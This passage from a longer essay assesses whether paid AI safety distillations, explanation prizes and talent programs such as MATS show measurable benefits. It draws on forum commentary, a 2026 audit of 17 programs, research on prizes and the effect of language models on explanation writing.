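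AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations, comes closer to being funded for explanation. Nanda gave it $5,000 and praised its explainer on how fast AI is improving. He also praised a proposed explainer on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which alignment researchers are still studying. But Joel Becker gave $72,000 of the $97,000 that AI Digest received from regrantors, and he was mainly interested in its tests of how AI systems behave outside standard benchmarks.

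## What is known about whether the explanations were read and used

No organizer of these schemes appears to have published a test of what readers learned from the explanations. The available evidence is the opinions of a few well-read forum members, some counts of the attention the explanations received, and research on fellowships and prizes in general.

### Verdicts on the wave of distillations

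The broadest judgment comes from the LessWrong reviewer who thought the field had been ready for a wave of distillations even without Wentworth's call. The reviewer commented on *Call For Distillers* no later than May 2024, probably for the site's review of posts from 2022, and called some of the resulting distillations great but many "kinda meh." The reviewer had started to flinch on seeing "distillation" in a title.

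The reviewer's explanation was that good distillation takes a lot of skill, and most people writing distillations were still learning. Writing them was a reasonable way to learn, but the practice pieces made the good explanations harder to find. Wentworth had asked for distillers who would invest in the skill, and contests and distillation exercises at SERI MATS did not automatically produce them.

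People can easily underestimate how much time readers spend looking for a good explanation. If a reader needs ten minutes to judge each explanation and half of them are good, finding a good one takes 20 minutes on average. If only one in five is good, it takes an average of 50 minutes, and many people will stop looking.

The experienced distiller had been harsher in 2022, and thought most forum distillations were useful only to their writers. The two commenters agree, but both gave general impressions, and neither separated paid work from unpaid. The 2022 comment also came before most of the writing that funders paid for.

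Supporters of these schemes can reply that training is a benefit in itself. The EA Forum user grant called distillation a great way to build and demonstrate skill. Hallgren argued in *The benefits of distillation in research* that it develops research taste, which he described as knowing where to look for information. Someone who has absorbed many ideas can restate a new problem in a form that known mathematics might solve.

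Not everyone sees a distillation as evidence of skill. One commenter on Wentworth's call had asked academics online about rewriting a textbook chapter in livelier language, with full credit to its author. Several called the idea theft, and the commenter warned would-be distillers that they might look lazy or dishonest. Another commenter thought a sentence of credit at the top would satisfy almost any academic.

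To measure what readers gain, an organizer could give two groups equal time, one with the original paper and the other with the explanation, and then apply Wentworth's test, in which readers have to use what they learned. Measuring what writers gain would require a comparison group of similar people who spent the same hours on exercises or a small research project, and someone to compare both groups' later work without knowing who had done what. A much easier check, which another commenter on the call suggested, is to sit beside one intended reader and have them think aloud as they read.

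If the main benefit turns out to be training the writers, organizers can let people submit privately, as the Berkeley contest did, so that forum readers don't have to sort through the weaker entries.

### What the usual measures can show

Page visits, such as AISafety.info's 15,000 a month, show how many people arrived but not how many read anything. Comments come from a much smaller and less typical group. Distill's editors suspected that for every critic they had many silent but happy readers. Their large audience and friendly informal feedback supported this, but some of the silent readers may have been confused.

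Karma at least allows comparisons. Of two explanations from 2022 that link to Wentworth's call, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* had 174 karma by May 2024, while a SERI MATS distillation of Evan Hubinger's work on training stories had 15. The gap could reflect the quality of the explanations, interest in the topics, or the appeal of pictures. One commenter on the call proposed paying distillers set amounts when their posts reached 10, 25 and 50 karma on the Alignment Forum. This would have rewarded popular topics as well as clear writing.

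Votes cast long after publication are somewhat better evidence, because voters have had time to see whether a post was useful. In LessWrong's review of 2022, members could nominate any of the 5,330 posts published that year, and 168 reached the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The 333 voters cast 5,007 votes, about 30 per finalist, but the 24 voters with the most karma cast 16 percent of the votes. Longtime forum members can judge whether an explanation is accurate, but they can't easily tell whether a newcomer would understand it.

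Links and citations show that another writer knew about a piece and thought it worth mentioning. By May 2024, about two dozen other posts had linked to Wentworth's call. Most were about careers, training or distillation schemes, and only a few explained research. Apart from two lists connected with the annual review, the last was published in April 2023, a year after the call. This fits the reviewer's account of a wave that did more to encourage beginners than to establish a profession. However, a distiller has no particular reason to link to the post that inspired the work.

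These measures are all taken after the money has been spent. A proposal in the discussion of Wentworth's call would have measured demand first, using quadratic funding. Readers put small sums toward the explanations they want, and a funder tops them up according to how many people contribute. The standard rule is to add the square roots of the contributions and square the result. If 25 researchers each offer $4 for an explanation of some theory, the writer receives (25 × 2)², or $2,500, whereas a single contribution of $100 brings the writer only $100. The method would have shown a funder which theories many researchers wanted explained, though newcomers can't contribute toward an explanation of something they have never heard of.

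Surveys are a way to ask people directly whether they benefited. Filan's application for his podcast grant included ratings of alignment resources, and funders also rely on surveys of people already in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, cites the team's surveys and conversations as evidence that earlier capacity-building had large effects on people now working on AI safety. Such a sample would not include people who came across a poor explanation and lost interest.

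The best evidence that an explanation was used is later research that depends on it. Someone still has to ask the researchers what they read and whether they could have managed with the original paper, because they may cite only the original after relying on the explanation to understand it, or cite the explanation only as a courtesy.

### The audit of talent programs

The claim that distillation trains and identifies researchers is about people's careers, and many larger programs make similar claims. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of these programs, including MATS, ARENA and PIBBSS. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the programs' published results and extract the figures, then checked every figure against the live page.

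| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programs. Only one of them, AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or give the number of graduates.

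MATS was among the most open of the 17. In its alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure includes the weak answer "possibly", and only 46 percent of alumni replied. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have gone into alignment research anyway, in which case MATS may partly be measuring how well it chooses applicants.

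A career counts as a gain to the field only if the person would not have had that career without the program and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The programs ask alumni about the first condition, but none of the 17 had published anything on the second, which would require asking employers.

The same reasoning applies to the Berkeley winners who now work in the field. Judges try to pick the most capable entrants, so winners should do better than losers even if the prize has no effect on them.

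Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. This is the idea behind regression discontinuity, a standard method in economics. If selectors score applicants and admit everyone above a cutoff, people just on either side of it should be nearly alike, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the program. The programs already have the scores, and an evaluator could check public profiles to see who was working in AI safety 18 months later, although past applicants might first have to consent to this use of their data.

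Scores near the cutoff seem to contain a lot of noise. When a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers, the new ratings differed from the originals by a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who had performed best had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average."

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to help people enter the field sooner, and that 10 percent of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had never published the results. He resisted a commenter's suggestion to admit some applicants by lottery, because the mentors are volunteers with limited time who choose their own fellows. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the near-miss comparison needs no lottery and could also test whether MATS speeds entry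 into the field, by measuring how long each group took to find a first role.

Someone with experience of ML4Good, another training program, objected that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 may matter more than the other 12 combined, but the near-miss comparison covers only the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the most difference near the cutoff. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it.

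Small numbers are a more serious obstacle for the distillation schemes. The Berkeley contest gave nine prizes of $250. Suppose that winning one raised a student's chance of entering AI safety from 30 to 50 percent, a very large effect for $250. About a quarter of the time, the nine students who just missed a prize would still enter the field in equal or greater numbers than the nine winners. Thomas-Walters recommended pooling results across programs for this reason, but that would require many more distillation contests than anyone has run.

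The audit quickly led one organization, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and the cost of each outcome. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### What research on other prizes suggests

Prizes have a much longer history than AI safety fellowships, but the evidence about prizes is not much better. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* (2022), a review by the research organization Rethink Priorities for Open Philanthropy, found only a few studies with a convincing comparison. Challenge Works (2026), which has designed and run more than 100 prizes and so has an interest in the answer, also found only a limited number of such studies.

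The most impressive study in the Rethink Priorities review concerns recognition prizes, which honor work already done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi matched scientific topics that had won one of 405 such prizes with similar topics that had not, and compared how the two groups changed. In the five to ten years after the award, the winning topics had 40 percent more publications than expected, and 37 percent more researchers entered them. This is encouraging for prizes like the Distill Prize, although the study covered research topics rather than explanations of them.

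The reviewers found one study of how prizes that set a goal in advance affect innovation itself. It examined nearly 2,000 awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England made between 1839 and 1939. In one version of the analysis, each additional medal was associated with an 8 percent rise in patents. The reviewers trusted the direction of the effect but doubted that the study would be much use to a modern funder.

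They also concluded that the amount of cash is only weakly related to results, and that a prestigious medal seems to motivate people more. Slepnev had worried about prestige when the AI Alignment Prize was losing entrants. However, the review focused mainly on prizes of at least $100,000. One of its authors said in the comments that money might matter more for small, unglamorous prizes, and a $250 award for a student essay is one.

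Challenge Works recommends prizes when a funder can define the goal clearly but doesn't know how to reach it. People have a fair idea of how to explain a paper, by studying it, finding examples and testing drafts on readers, but Richardson could not define a standard for a good result. Prizes therefore seem better suited to explanations with a measurable goal, such as getting computer science students to solve a set of problems after an hour's reading.

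*Notes on how prizes may fail* (Wildeford, 2022) observes that prizes are often too small to justify the work, that people can't gamble with their finances, and that many can't afford to work for months before being paid. Organizers also tend to think they have explained what they want when they haven't. Wildeford suggested offering start-up money and many smaller awards. Berkeley's 17 prizes followed the second suggestion, and AISafety.info dealt with the first problem by paying stipends instead of running a contest.

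A commenter on *Notes on how prizes may fail* pointed out that prizes take labor that never appears in a funder's accounts. Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize had about 143 entries, and the commenter guessed that each took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge, or about two years of full-time work in total. This estimate leaves out people who started an entry but never submitted it. Others thought the work was worthwhile because it produced so many independent views. An explanation contest benefits less from having many entrants, since forty students explaining the same paper mostly duplicate one another.

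Publicity also has mixed effects. One person in the same discussion was more willing to enter a contest if few people would see the entry, because publishing something poor seemed worse than missing a prize. Another thought people without a reputation might enter mainly for the status. Requiring public posts would give explanations readers and critics, but might put off some of the beginners the student contests were meant to attract.

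### Explanations on demand

Paid explanations now compete with language models. In 2022 a reader of Wentworth's call asked "At what point can large language models start to do distillation", and someone replied that training GPT-3 on forum posts would probably be mostly entertaining. A reader can now give a model a difficult paper, ask for an explanation at any level, and then ask about whatever is still unclear, which used to require a teacher.

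This weakens the economic case for funding. In the earlier invented example, 100 hours of writing cost $4,000 and saved 200 readers two hours each. If a model would already have saved each reader an hour and a half, the human explanation saves them only 30 minutes each, or 100 hours in all. That only equals the time spent writing, and the funder pays $40 for each hour saved instead of $10.

But writers can use the models too. If a model cuts the writing and checking to 25 hours, the bill falls to $1,000 and the cost returns to $10 an hour. Thomas-Walters did this on the audit, using AI for the first search and doing the checking personally. The checking is necessary, as the invented titles in the 2025 shallow review showed.

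Another reason to keep paying for public explanations is that specialists can correct them, as they did on AISafety.info. In a private conversation with a model, the only person checking the explanation is the one who needed it. In 2022, a commenter imagined a language model as a teacher once someone could guarantee that it was truthful, but no such guarantee exists.

Papers often leave out things readers want to know, such as why the researcher chose the problem. A person can ask the researcher, but a language model working from the published text has no reliable way to fill the gap. Language models have therefore weakened the case for funding summaries of finished papers more than the case for funding interviews and adjunct distillers.

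Interactive explanations took so much work that they once looked like another human specialty. In 2025 Topos Institute published a proposal to reduce that work through reuse. Researchers would cite an existing diagram or interactive widget and embed it in their own articles, much as programmers reuse code. The main barrier is that most research still appears in static formats such as PDF. Reuse would also make it easier to measure whether explanations are useful, because each embedded copy would be a visible sign that another researcher had found one useful.

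The argument that writing explanations trains students holds only if the students do the work themselves. A student who has a model write the explanation may learn very little from it. Contest judges can no longer assume that a fluent essay with an original example came from someone who understood the paper. An organizer who wants to find promising researchers could question the finalists in person. This would take more of the judges' time than reading, but it would catch misunderstandings that a polished essay can hide.
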